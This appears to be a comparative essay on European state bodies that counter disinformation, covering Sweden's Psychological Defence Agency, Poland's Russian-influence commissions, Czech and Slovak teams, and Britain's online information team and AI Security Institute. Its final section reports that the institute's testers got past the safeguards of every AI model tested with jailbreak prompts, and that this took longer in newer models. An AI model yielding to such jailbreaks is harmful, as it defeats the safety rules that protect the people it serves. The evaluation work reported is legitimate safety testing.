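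## Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and its predecessor

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency looks for foreign influence campaigns, reports on them to the government and trains officials to respond. It opened on 1 January 2022 and survived a change of government that October, which Viginum has not yet had to do. An earlier government had closed its predecessor, the country's Cold War board for psychological defence, at the end of 2008. Once Sweden decided it needed a replacement, setting one up took more than three years.

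### The old board

Swedish planners in the early 1950s expected an invader to use propaganda and rumours to persuade people to stop fighting. A 1953 inquiry wrote that the front line ran through the mind of every citizen, and the defence ministry's (Försvarsdepartementet) 2026 *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar* repeats the observation. A planning board followed in 1954, and the National Board of Psychological Defence replaced it in 1985. The new board planned how the state would inform the public in a war, helped newspapers and broadcasters prepare to keep publishing, paid for research on propaganda and polled Swedes on their willingness to defend the country.

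By 2008 the board's work looked like preparation for an unlikely war. Sweden had dismantled most of its civil defence after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Fredrik Reinfeldt's centre-right government wanted one agency to handle everything from forest fires to war. The board closed four months after Russia invaded Georgia, and the government merged parts of it with parts of two larger agencies, for rescue services and emergency management, to form the civil contingencies agency, MSB, in 2009. Reinfeldt had taken office in 2006 after twelve years of Social Democratic rule, but the closure looks more like an administrative reorganisation than a partisan attack.

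Greasley and Hanretty would count this merger as a termination, although much of the work continued at MSB, including the research funding and the contacts with media companies. Sweden no longer had an office that worked only on psychological defence. By 2020 MSB's task of countering influence campaigns came from its annual funding letter. The Swedish Institute, which promotes the country abroad, had its own assignment on disinformation, and the foreign ministry received the EU's alerts.

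### The inquiry

Sweden's Social Democrat-led government ordered an inquiry into a new agency on 16 August 2018, less than a month before an election. Anders Danielsson, a county governor, led the inquiry, with experts from the armed forces, the security service, MSB and two public broadcasters. *En ny myndighet för att stärka det psykologiska försvaret* (Psykförsvarsutredningen, 2020) concluded that nobody was clearly in charge of psychological defence, that agencies might not know enough about each other's work, and that some were probably duplicating it.

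Danielsson proposed an agency under a single director general, with an advisory council to give outsiders some insight into its work. The agency would coordinate other agencies without taking over their decisions. For example, if someone spread lies about a hospital, the hospital would normally respond, and the agency would help.

Some of the agencies that commented on the plan criticised it. MSB (2020) agreed that psychological defence needed strengthening, but warned that a separate agency would cost much more and take a long time to set up. The Public Health Agency (Folkhälsomyndigheten) opposed the new body outright in *Betänkandet SOU 2020:29 En ny myndighet för att stärka det psykologiska försvaret* (2020). MSB had an interest in keeping the work, but it was right about the delay. Leaving the work inside MSB would have been quicker, but psychological defence would have remained a minor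 task in a large agency, where a later government could shrink it without many people noticing.

### Its instruction and its limits

The Swedish government founded the Psychological Defence Agency by ordinance, which it can issue and amend without a vote in parliament, the Riksdag. It last rewrote the agency's list of tasks in October 2025, in Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2021:936)* (2025). The first task is to identify and analyse "improper" information influence and other misleading information aimed at Sweden or Swedish interests, and to support those who respond to it.

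Danielsson's inquiry had added the word "improper" to keep the agency away from ordinary persuasion, and it described criticism of the government and its policies as a legitimate part of free debate. In practice, according to the agency's annual report (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, *Årsredovisning 2025*, 2026), influence counts as improper only if a foreign actor is behind it and intends to do harm or to affect Swedes' perceptions, decisions or behaviour. This is looser than France's four tests, because almost all political communication is meant to affect somebody's views. Analysts also ask whether the actor is using manipulative or inauthentic methods. But it is mainly the foreign-actor test that keeps them out of Swedish politics, and the task in the ordinance doesn't contain the word "foreign".

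The school shooting in Örebro in February 2025 was a borderline case because the crime was domestic and much of the speculation about it came from ordinary Swedes. The agency went on television and radio to urge people not to spread unconfirmed information, warning that hostile actors might exploit the confusion. The advice was sensible and did not require the agency to rule on any particular claim. But the same reasoning could justify a statement about nearly any national crisis.

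The agency cannot remove posts or give orders to the media. It helps news organisations when they ask, and pays Fojo, a journalism institute, to run courses on disinformation.

### What ministers can and cannot order

Swedish ministries are small, and separate agencies do most of the state's work. The constitution forbids anyone, including parliament, to decide how an agency should rule in a particular case when it applies a law or uses public power over an individual or a municipality. The government also makes decisions collectively, so a minister acting alone generally cannot give an agency orders.

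The first of these rules protects the Psychological Defence Agency less than it protects an agency such as the tax authority, because an analysis of a Russian network of fake accounts isn't a ruling on anybody's rights. If a minister wanted the agency to label an embarrassing story as foreign influence, the clearer obstacle would be having to persuade the whole cabinet to make a formal decision, which would normally leave a public record. An informal phone call to the director general would leave much less of a record.

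The government has many lawful ways to steer the agency. It can amend the ordinance, set goals and reporting duties in the annual funding letter, give the agency extra assignments, choose its director general, usually for six years, and move a director general to another state job. On 28 July 2026, less than seven weeks before an election, the government told the agency to help carry out the new national strategy (Regeringskansliet, *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar*, 2026). The same day, it gave part of the strategy to MSB, by then renamed the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, which was to develop support for media companies' emergency planning (Regeringskansliet, *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för civilt försvar att utveckla stödet till medieföretagens beredskapsplanering*, 2026). The old board had worked on this before 2009, so the Psychological Defence Agency still doesn't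 have all of its predecessor's tasks.

Unlike Viginum, a Swedish agency normally decides for itself what to tell the public, which matters for political capture. But the Psychological Defence Agency also sends a lot to the government privately, including 37 written reports in 2025, and outsiders cannot easily check what it leaves out of its public statements.

### Money and staff

The agency had 49 employees at the end of 2022, 57 a year later, 77 at the end of 2024 and 86 at the end of 2025. The government money it spent on its own operations rose from 135.5 million kronor in 2023 to 151.2 million in 2024 and 167.2 million (about €15 million) in 2025. Research grants added 12 million kronor in 2025.

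Sweden spends more on the agency than France spends on Viginum, although it has less than a sixth of France's population. The comparison slightly overstates Sweden's spending on similar work, because about 45% of the agency's money goes to training, research and other preparation. The operational side, which does the work most like Viginum's, cost 94.7 million kronor in 2025.

Ten people left the agency in 2025, compared with one in 2024, and yearly turnover rose from 1.5% to 12.3%. The agency says the new rate is normal for a Swedish state body and that the earlier rate was low because nearly everyone was new. It also hired 18 people that year, so it does not appear to be losing capacity.

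### The claim that Sweden kidnaps Muslim children

The first big disinformation campaign the agency faced began in late 2021, before the agency opened. Posts and videos, many in Arabic, claimed that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Accounts abroad, some of them Islamist, spread the claim to large audiences.

The accusation was false, but Swedish law does allow social services, with a court's approval, to take children into care against their parents' wishes if the children face serious harm. Some of the videos showed real removals, and some of the people sharing them were parents in Sweden who had lost custody and believed that officials had treated them unfairly.

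In early 2022 the agency warned the public about the campaign, and it has since monitored the claims and shared its assessments with the other authorities involved. In February 2023 the new centre-right government formally assigned the agency to counter rumours and disinformation about social services. It still received money for this work in 2025, when it spent 830,000 kronor and reported that foreign activity on the subject had fallen well below earlier levels.

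The foreign-actor test worked reasonably well here because the agency could expose the accounts abroad without ruling on any family's case. The agency could not settle whether social services treat immigrant families fairly, and an official warning about disinformation can sound like a dismissal of that question, as it did to some Muslim campaigners. Their complaint has some merit, but it is better directed at ministers and social services, who had to answer the parents.

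The fall in activity also does not show that the agency's work succeeded, because campaigns fade by themselves, and from 2023 this one competed for attention with another about Quran burnings in Sweden. The agency has paid for two studies of the social-services campaign, one by a consultancy and one by Linnaeus University. A comparison of trust in social services among Arabic-speaking parents before and after the official response would be better evidence.

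### Objections from left, right and the press

On the left, the main worry is guilt by association. In 2017, before the agency existed, the researchers Martin Kragh and Sebastian Åsberg included the culture pages of Aftonbladet, a left-leaning newspaper, in an article on Russian influence in Sweden, and the newspaper protested strongly. A Swede whose opposition to joining NATO in 2022 suited the Russian government might reasonably have feared similar treatment from a state agency. Under the agency's definition, agreeing with a foreign government doesn't make anyone a foreign actor, which answers this worry fairly well.

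The left can also complain that the agency does too little. In May 2024 the broadcaster TV4 reported that the communications department of the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party then supporting the government, was running anonymous accounts that attacked its opponents. The accounts used a method that the agency looks for in foreign campaigns, but they were Swedish, so they fell outside its remit. Closing this gap would mean asking a government agency to investigate the government's allies and rivals, which would probably destroy the agency's cross-party support.

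Libertarians on the right object to the state shaping its citizens' opinions at all. Their objection is strongest against the agency's work on the "will to defend", on which it held four seminars in 2025 and published a report. Unlike detecting fake accounts, promoting willingness to defend the country is an attempt to change people's minds. The agency's supporters reply that Sweden has conscription and has always told people what it expects of them in a war. This reply is fair as long as the agency describes duties and risks openly and stays out of arguments about defence policy.

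The concern for press freedom is that the state should not teach journalists which stories to distrust. The public educational broadcaster UR noted in *Sveriges Utbildningsradio AB:s yttrande över betänkandet* (2020) that the agency would mainly operate in peacetime, when journalists have less reason to accept official guidance. The agency keeps some distance by using Fojo for courses and, since 2025, an outside organiser for its media conferences. These arrangements reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the agency still chooses what to fund.

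### Two elections

The Social Democrats lost power in the September 2022 election, when the agency was less than nine months old. Ulf Kristersson of the centre-right Moderates formed a government with the Christian Democrats and Liberals, and the Sweden Democrats supported it from outside. Kristersson kept the agency, though a hostile government could easily have closed it, and made its first head, Henrik Landerholm, his national security adviser. Landerholm was a former Moderate member of parliament whom the Social Democrats had appointed to run the agency, so both sides had reason to trust him. Magnus Hjort, who had been secretary to Danielsson's inquiry, replaced him at the agency. The government then strengthened the agency's operations and training for 2024 to 2026, according to Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar's *Budgetunderlag 2026–2028* (2025).

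Before the election of 13 September 2026, the Psychological Defence Agency told the public that Sweden was not currently a priority target for Russian influence, and that foreign activity was well below the levels of 2022 and 2023. An agency seeking a bigger budget would have had an incentive to describe a greater threat.

The election nearly produced a second change of power. Preliminary results gave the centre-left parties 176 seats to the right's 173 (Cole, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, 2026), but the centre-left parties could not agree on a government, and the Centre Party then changed sides. On 30 November the Riksdag approved Kristersson as prime minister with 127 votes in favour and 158 against (Sveriges riksdag, *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister*, 2026), because Swedish rules require 175 votes against to block a candidate.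 The Sweden Democrats abstained and remain outside the cabinet (Xinhua, *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM*, 2026).

The new government took office on 4 December with the same prime minister. Pål Jonson stayed as defence minister, while Tobias Karlström replaced Carl-Oskar Bohlin as minister for civil defence (Regeringskansliet, *Tobias Karlström*, 2026). This continuity makes it a much weaker test of the agency's durability than the 2022 change of government.

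### Design or agreement about Russia?

The agency's legal form doesn't explain much of its survival, because the old board was also an agency under the government and was still closed. The big difference between 2008 and 2022 was the threat from Russia. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began eight weeks after the agency opened, and Sweden applied to join NATO that May. Closing the agency then would have been hard for a government to justify. Even before the invasion, the Defence Commission, where the parliamentary parties discuss long-term defence policy, had agreed that psychological defence work was poorly coordinated.

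The Gender Equality Agency has the same legal form as the Psychological Defence Agency but a much more disputed purpose. It opened in January 2018. That December, while Sweden had a caretaker government, the Riksdag passed a budget from the Moderates and Christian Democrats that would have closed it. A new government led by the Social Democrats saved it a few months later. Sweden's rules against ministerial interference did not protect the agency because they apply to decisions in individual cases, and the opposition had enough votes to remove its funding.

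The Psychological Defence Agency's design probably did more to keep it out of trouble. Its remit and powers are limited. It also doesn't fund companies that rate Swedish newspapers, so it has avoided the disputes that damaged the American units. These limits made it easier for parties that disagree about nearly everything else to keep supporting it. No government is known to have pressed the agency to change a finding, so it is less clear how well the rules would protect its judgement.

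The parties in Kristersson's new coalition hold 136 of the Riksdag's 349 seats, so the opposition could again pass its own budget. If agreement about Russia weakened, the Psychological Defence Agency would have no more legal protection against such a budget than the Gender Equality Agency had in 2018.

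## Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia: bodies remade after elections

Agreement about Russia helped Sweden's agency survive a change of government. Poland's two main parties also see Russia as a serious threat, but each accuses the other of having served Russian interests. Each set up a commission to investigate, one in 2023 and the other in 2024, and neither is still working. Czech and Slovak parties disagree more about whether the state should counter disinformation at all, and governments in both countries have mostly reshaped small teams through internal decisions.

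### The PiS commission of 2023

The right-wing Law and Justice party (PiS) governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. In its last year in power, its majority in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed an act creating a commission on Russian influence on Poland's internal security between 2007 and 2022. The act took effect on 31 May 2023, less than five months before an election.

The commission's main job was to decide whether individual former officials or managers of state companies had acted under Russian influence and harmed Poland. It could also look into Russian influence on the media, charities, political parties and the spread of false information. The act defined influence so broadly that a lawful meeting with a Russian diplomat could count. The commission could demand classified files from the intelligence services and ask prosecutors to search premises. A witness who repeatedly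 ignored a summons could be fined up to 50,000 zloty (about €11,000).

According to KIRP, the national chamber of legal advisers, the original act also let the commission impose three sanctions, each for up to ten years: loss of a security clearance, loss of a weapons permit, and a ban on posts that involve spending public money. Human Rights Watch (2023) described the last as a ban on holding public office and running for election. KIRP's list does not mention candidacy, but ministers control public money, so a banned politician might have won an election and still been unable to govern.

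According to the Dziennik Ustaw, the official journal, the commission could ban a person from handling public money only if it thought the person was likely to act under Russian influence again and cause serious damage. This was a weak safeguard, because the commission itself would have made the prediction.

### Why critics called it "lex Tusk"

Donald Tusk led Civic Platform, the largest opposition party, and had been prime minister from 2007 to 2014, nearly half the period under investigation. PiS had often accused him of being too friendly to Russia. The Sejm majority would choose all nine members, and the prime minister would pick the chair from among them. The first report was originally planned for mid-September, a few weeks before the election, according to Szczerbiak (2023), a political scientist who set out both sides' arguments.

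PiS replied that in October 2022 Tusk himself had called for an inquiry into Russian influence on energy policy. It also argued that voters had a right to know how their leaders had dealt with Russia, that the period under investigation included seven years of its own rule, and that anyone the commission punished could go to an administrative court.

The point about Tusk's own request is weaker than it sounds, because he had wanted a parliamentary committee that would have included the opposition and could not have barred anyone from a post. Critics said the right of appeal was also limited, since an administrative court could check only whether the commission had followed procedure. The two sides disagreed about whether a ban would take effect before the court ruled.

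President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, proposed removing the sanctions four days after approving the act. Szczerbiak thought US criticism had probably influenced him more than EU criticism. The European Commission opened legal proceedings on 8 June, while the original act was still in force, as reported in Notes from Poland's *EU launches legal action against Poland over Russian influence commission* (2023).

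The amended law, which Duda signed on 2 August, dropped all three sanctions. It also barred members of parliament from the commission and let the commissioners elect their own chair. Anyone the commission found to have acted under Russian influence could now take the case to an ordinary appeal court, and the finding had no effect until that court ruled. These details are in the consolidated text, the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 14 kwietnia 2023 r. o Państwowej Komisji* (2023).

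The amendment fixed the worst legal problem, but the governing majority still chose every member. Days before Duda signed it, the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommended repealing the whole act. It warned that the majority could easily use the law to eliminate opponents, and that the proceedings alone could stigmatise a candidate. It also asked why a body meant to protect Poland from Russia could not examine anything after 2022, while the war in Ukraine continued (the Council of Europe's *Poland* (2023)).

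### Three months of work

The Sejm appointed the commission's nine members on 30 August. PiS had proposed all of them, and most opposition parties neither nominated anyone nor voted, according to PAP's *Nine members of alleged Russian influence commission appointed*. The boycott made the commission look partisan, though opposition candidates could not have won seats without PiS votes.

PiS lost its majority on 15 October. On 22 November, Civic Platform and its allies asked the new Sejm to dismiss the commission's members. The vote was on 29 November. That morning the commission's chair, the historian Sławomir Cenckiewicz, unexpectedly announced an interim report, which recommended keeping Tusk and four of his former ministers out of posts responsible for state security. Cenckiewicz said that Poland's military counterintelligence service had signed an agreement with Russia's FSB while Tusk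 was prime minister, and had fallen under Russian influence. Tusk replied that this was what the commission "was supposed to do from the very beginning", as quoted in Notes from Poland's *Outgoing government's Russian influence commission recommends Tusk not hold public office* (2023).

An agreement between a NATO member's counterintelligence service and the FSB is a reasonable subject for an inquiry. But the commission recommended something close to the sanction that parliament had removed in the summer, and it did so in a report rather than a formal decision, which the five men could have appealed. The recommendation had no legal force, and Tusk became prime minister two weeks later.

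That evening, 45 days after the election, the Sejm's new majority dismissed eight members, and the ninth resigned before the vote. The act let the Sejm appoint members, which had allowed PiS to fill every seat, and also let it remove them without giving a reason. The new majority therefore needed only resolutions to dismiss them, even though the PiS government was still in office.

Abolishing the commission was harder. The new majority passed a bill to do so in July 2024, but Duda vetoed it, and the government lacked the three-fifths majority to override him (Notes from Poland (2024)). Stefaniak (2025), a deputy head of the prime minister's office, told parliament in October 2025 that the act remained the commission's legal basis but that the commission had no members and did no work. Like the US Office of Technology Assessment, it could therefore return without a new founding law. A PiS-led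 majority could appoint nine new members, who would have all the powers in the amended act.

### Tusk's commission of 2024

Tusk created his own commission by a prime minister's order on 21 May 2024, five months after taking office. It covered Russian and Belarusian influence from 2004 to 2024, a period that included both parties' earlier terms and the current government's first months.

| | PiS commission | Tusk's commission |
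|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Act of parliament | Prime minister's order |
| Who chose the members | The Sejm majority | The prime minister and other ministers |
| Who could remove them | The Sejm, at any time | The minister who chose them, normally with the consent of two-thirds of the commission |
| Witnesses | Could summon and fine them | Could not summon them |
| Sanctions | Bans of up to ten years, until August 2023 | None |
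| Reporting duty | Yearly public report | Reports to the prime minister |
| Output | One interim report | Three papers, two of them classified |
| Time at work | Three months | Almost 14 months |
| Cost | About 0.5 million zloty | About 3.3 million zloty |

Tusk's commission was much less dangerous to the people it investigated, because it could only read documents, write reports and notify prosecutors. But it was less open. The order that created it, Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie nr 55 Prezesa Rady Ministrów* (2024), did not require a public report. Tusk defended this by saying the commission would "act discreetly" and hold no media hearings (Notes from Poland (2024)). This spared the accused a public spectacle but prevented outsiders from checking most of the evidence.

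The government side again controlled every appointment. The justice minister chose General Jarosław Stróżyk, the serving head of military counterintelligence, as chair. Under the order, Tomasz Siemoniak could name one or two members as interior minister and one or two more as coordinator of the special services. Siemoniak was one of the four former ministers whom the PiS commission had wanted to keep out of security posts.

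Tusk denied that he would use the commission against the opposition, but when he launched it he named Antoni Macierewicz, a deputy leader of PiS and former defence minister, as a person of interest. In its best-known conclusion, in October 2024, the commission unanimously recommended sending its material to prosecutors to assess whether Macierewicz had committed "diplomatic treason", according to slides from the commission (Komisja do spraw wpływów rosyjskich i białoruskich). Stróżyk said that Macierewicz's decisions had weakened Poland's defences before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine (ABC News' *Poland's commission looking into Russian influences finds ex-defense minister at fault*).

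*Brief specjalny*, a government summary by Biuro Komunikacji i Promocji, says the commission found actions that fitted Russian and Belarusian aims and their secret services' usual methods. This is a loose test, because a government can make a bad decision that helps Russia without any foreign involvement. For example, the commission criticised the hasty closure of 10 of the internal security agency's 15 regional offices in 2017, which may well have helped Russia.

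Marcin Przydacz, a PiS member of parliament, said the commission was political from the start because ministers, rather than parliament, had chosen its members (Notes from Poland). He was right about the appointments, but when his own party had used a parliamentary vote, the resulting membership was no more balanced.

The commission's one full public report, from January 2025, dealt with disinformation and included case studies of Polish-language websites and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. This is much closer to what Viginum or the Swedish agency does. A classified annual report followed in April. Myrcha (2026), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that Tusk had abolished the commission by another order on 30 July 2025. Its members had more protection from individual dismissal than the PiS appointees, but this did not help them because the prime minister could close the whole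 body by order.

### Was either commission captured?

The PiS commission is the clearest case so far of a body whose design made it easy for the party in power to capture. Its timing, membership and only report all suggested that it was aimed at one opponent, and the original sanctions would have let it damage him without a court first examining the evidence. Nobody has shown, however, that PiS leaders told its members what to find. Critics identified the problem before any members were appointed, whereas "capture" usually implies that a body starts out neutral.

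The case against Tusk's commission is weaker. It began after an election, had no power over anyone's career and left any criminal charges to prosecutors. But the opposition chose none of its members, and Tusk publicly named a suspect on the day he created it. To produce findings that PiS voters might believe, the commission needed at least some members whom PiS trusted.

### The Czech Republic

The Czech Interior Ministry opened its Centre Against Terrorism and Hybrid Threats on 1 January 2017, with about twenty staff. "Hybrid threats" are hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and covert propaganda. A national security audit had recommended creating the centre. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes it as essentially an analytical and communications unit. The centre could publish corrections but not remove anything from the internet.

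President Miloš Zeman attacked the plan for the centre in his Christmas address, a few days before it opened, saying that nobody had a monopoly on truth and that the country did not need censorship or thought police. His opposition somewhat reduced public trust in the centre but did not close it, because a Czech president does not run the Interior Ministry. The centre survived the elections of 2017 and 2021. The 2017 election was a fairly easy test, because Andrej Babiš, who became prime minister that December, led a party that had belonged to the coalition that opened the centre.

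Petr Fiala's centre-right Czech government took office in December 2021. In March 2022 it created the post of commissioner for media and disinformation and appointed Michal Klíma, a former newspaper publisher. It abolished the post in February 2023, with no election in between. As with the American Disinformation Governance Board, the government that created the post also ended it, and could do so by its own decision.

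Fiala's ministers moved the work to a group under the national security adviser. According to rozanek.cz, a Czech website, they also adopted an analysis which found that the country lacked the tools and staff to respond effectively to a serious foreign information operation. That makes it very unlikely that they closed Klíma's post because the problem was solved. His job had combined media policy and disinformation, which made it easy to accuse him of deciding which journalists the state should favour.

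An interview in the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Support for Ukraine will Remain a Stable Element of Czech Foreign Policy* argues for treating disinformation as one of several hybrid threats, alongside sabotage and attacks on hospital computers, in order to move the debate away from censorship. The Interior Ministry centre had taken this approach from the beginning, which may be one reason it outlasted the commissioner. But security work is usually more secret, so the public learns less about how officials decide what counts as a threat.

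Babiš returned to power in December 2025, after the election of 3 and 4 October, with a government that included the far-right SPD. The new government announced 322 job cuts across the state administration from January 2026, around 100 of them in the Government Office, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. Fiala had placed a coordinator for strategic communication, the army officer Otakar Foltýn, in that office in 2024. The figures cover whole institutions and do not separate out posts that dealt with disinformation. The Interior Ministry was not among the five institutions with announced figures, but more cuts could follow.

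Another risk is that a ministry reporting on extremism or disinformation has an obvious incentive to go easy on its own government's partners, and it can do so without cutting any staff. In July 2026, critics objected that the Interior Ministry's annual report on extremism did not mention SPD (Expats.cz's *Czech news in brief for July 21*). The ministry may have had a defensible reason for the omission, and the omission is not evidence about the hybrid-threats centre.

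### Slovakia

Robert Fico's party won the Slovak election of 30 September 2023, and he returned as prime minister on 25 October. Earlier governments had set up small teams in several ministries to counter disinformation. Daniel Milo led the Interior Ministry's centre for countering hybrid threats, and the police ran a popular Facebook page that exposed hoaxes and scams.

Milo left, and the centre lost much of its public role. The police page covered online fraud more and political falsehoods less. Ministers also reportedly closed strategic communication teams elsewhere or merged them into ordinary press departments. Changes to staffing and internal structure need no vote and often leave no published order, so the evidence is thinner than for Poland and each change is hard to date exactly. Most seem to have come within about a year of the election.

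Fico and his allies argued that officials had used the word "disinformation" for opinions they disliked. They had some grounds for complaint. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, parliament let the National Security Authority block websites for several months, and it blocked a few, including the pro-Russian site Hlavné správy, without publishing detailed reasons. This supported requiring published reasons and a court's approval for blocking, but it gave little reason to weaken teams that analysed Russian campaigns and could not block websites.

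The government also gave official standing to claims that such teams would once have challenged. In January 2024 it appointed Peter Kotlár, a member of parliament from a nationalist party in the governing coalition, to investigate the handling of the pandemic. That October he called for a halt to mRNA vaccines, claiming they could alter human DNA. Medical authorities reject that claim.

Fico's coalition had to pass a law to abolish or replace institutions established by statute, and it had enough seats to do so. In March 2024, less than six months after the election, it abolished the Special Prosecutor's Office, which handled corruption cases. In July it replaced the public broadcaster with a new one, which cut short the director general's term. Because these changes required legislation, opponents had a few months to protest and a bill to argue over, while supporters of the ministry teams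 mostly had neither.

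## Britain's online information team and its AI Security Institute

Britain has two monitoring bodies that ministers created without a statute. Labour inherited both from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept them. The older one began as the Counter Disinformation Unit, which looked for false claims on social media and passed some posts to platforms. The younger one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests advanced AI models. Ministers have renamed both to stress security. Both belonged to the technology department at the time of the election. Since then, AISI has gained money and the prime minister's attention, while it has become hard to tell even which department the other team belongs to.

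| | Online information team | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2019, in the culture department | 2023, in the technology department |
| Founding instrument | Internal decision | Internal decision |
| Examines | Posts and campaigns on social media | AI models |
| Hold over companies | Can flag posts, but platforms decide | Can test models that companies choose to share |
| Security name since | Autumn 2023 | February 2025 |
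| Publishes | Very little about its cases | Regular evaluations and research |

### Flagging posts in the pandemic

The culture department set up the Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 to watch for false claims around elections, and expanded its work in March 2020 to cover the pandemic. The unit analysed public posts, partly through contractors such as Logically, a British company that used AI to sort posts in large numbers. It had no legal power over platforms, but its "trusted flagger" status meant that moderators looked at its reports before ordinary users' complaints. They then judged the posts by the platform's own rules.

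This resembled CISA's switchboarding in the United States, but the British government also helped set the rules for platforms. In November 2020 Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed with ministers to respond faster to flagged posts about vaccines, and accepted that no company should profit from vaccine disinformation. Ministers were then preparing what became the Online Safety Act, which lets a regulator fine platforms. A company could still refuse a request, but it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials making it.

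Few politicians objected at the time. Labour, then in opposition, wanted emergency legislation to penalise companies that left anti-vaccine falsehoods online.

### What Big Brother Watch found

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, published the report *Ministry of Truth* in January 2023. Its evidence came from freedom of information requests and from requests people made under data protection law to see what the government held about them. The documents showed that officials had recorded lawful criticism of pandemic policy by public figures, including David Davis, a former Conservative minister who had questioned the modelling behind forecasts of deaths, and the journalists Peter Hitchens and Toby Young.

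Some of these records came from outside the Counter Disinformation Unit. The email saying that Hitchens wanted to advance an anti-lockdown agenda and influence a Commons vote came from the Rapid Response Unit, a separate Cabinet Office team that closed in 2022. The report also covered an army unit and other teams. Press coverage often failed to distinguish between them, so the government could answer for one unit without answering for the rest.

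In June 2023 The Telegraph reported more cases, this time involving the Counter Disinformation Unit. The unit's monitoring had picked up Alexandre de Figueiredo, a vaccine researcher who had questioned the case for vaccinating all children, and Molly Kingsley, who campaigned against closing schools.

The government replied that the unit studied trends and did not monitor individuals, and that people's names appeared only because they had written popular posts. It also said that the unit had a blanket ban on referring posts by journalists, politicians or political parties to platforms. If staff kept to the ban, that answers the most serious charge in the cases of Davis, Hitchens and Young. But the ban did not cover de Figueiredo, an academic, or Kingsley, a campaigning parent, who have as much right to criticise the government as a columnist does.

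The documents are good evidence that officials logged criticism, but much weaker evidence of censorship, because most of them show only that people were named in monitoring reports, not that their posts were flagged. Outsiders could have settled the question with a list of the posts the unit flagged and what each platform did about them, but the government did not publish one. People whose posts the unit had flagged would not have known to ask for their records.

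### A security name without security oversight

In the autumn of 2023 ministers renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. They said it now worked mainly on threats to national security and public safety, such as Russian propaganda and interference in elections. That may well have been true, but the new name did not require the team to keep to those threats. Viginum and Sweden's agency apply tests for whether a foreign actor is involved, and the British team has no published equivalent.

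The name did make secrecy easier to justify. Departments can refuse freedom of information requests to protect national security, and such a refusal sounds more natural from a team with "national security" in its name.

Peers had already tried to find out more in 2023, when they proposed that the Online Safety Bill require ministers to report what they had asked platforms to do about misinformation. The final act did not include this duty. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, had complained for some time that ministers were moving security work into ordinary departments outside its formal remit. The renamed team was a good example, since the government considered its work too sensitive to describe to the public, but the committee had no standing right to examine the department it worked in.

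### The riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, less than four weeks after Labour took office, a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. False posts gave the killer, who came from Cardiff, a Muslim-sounding name and called him an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Rioters then attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

The online information team contacted platforms during the riots. Some of its emails became public a year later through the US House Judiciary Committee, which Jim Jordan chairs, and The Telegraph reported on them. In one email, an official described a large volume of anti-immigrant content and "concerning narratives" about a "two-tier" police system, and asked what the platform was doing in response. Officials also flagged a post about a refused request for information on where asylum seekers were living.

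The government said it would not apologise for flagging content that broke platforms' own rules and could lead to violence. That is a strong defence for flagging posts that misidentified a murderer while crowds were attacking mosques. It doesn't work for posts about "two-tier policing", the political complaint that the police treated white protesters more harshly than others. The complaint may have been wrong, and some rioters used it as an excuse, but it was a criticism of the state and broke no obvious rule. In the reported emails, the team left decisions to the company, so there is no evidence of coercion in them. But they do show that the team raised domestic political opinion with a platform about nine months after ministers gave the team a national security name.

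A second dispute, in 2025, concerned a tool for analysing social media that the company Faculty had built for the department for about £2.3 million. According to papers obtained by Big Brother Watch, the tool was in use for national security but could be moved to any other priority. Software is often adaptable, and the papers don't prove that anyone had misused the tool. But with no statute and no published limit on subjects, its use depends heavily on the minister's judgment.

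Other critics thought the state was doing too little. The Commons science and technology committee, led by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, investigated how false claims had fed the riots. It concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act did not deal properly with harmful but legal misinformation.

The team's present status is unclear. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, abolished the technology department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that he was merging it with the business department and returning digital policy to the culture department, where the team had started. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one.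 The team may have returned to the culture department, moved to the Cabinet Office or lost its separate identity. Ministers could make any of these changes as quietly as Slovak ministers reshaped their own teams.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park where several leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release.

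The initial sum was more than ten times what the American institute first received. AI companies pay far more than the civil service, so AISI needed more than a large budget to attract staff, and it got permission to hire quickly and to pay above normal government rates. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister, put its technical staff at over a hundred. The 2025 spending review gave it about £240 million over several years.

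Companies were slower to share their models than the Bletchley announcement had implied. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big laboratories had still not given AISI access to their models before release. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The agreements on access are mostly private, so outsiders don't know how long the testers get, what they may examine, or whether a company can ask for changes to a report.

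### What AISI publishes

AISI's early reports protected the companies by not naming their models. In May 2024 it described tests on five models, identified only by colour, so a business deciding which one to buy could not tell how any particular product had performed. All five remained highly vulnerable to simple "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Later reports on the Anthropic and OpenAI models used their real names.

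In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

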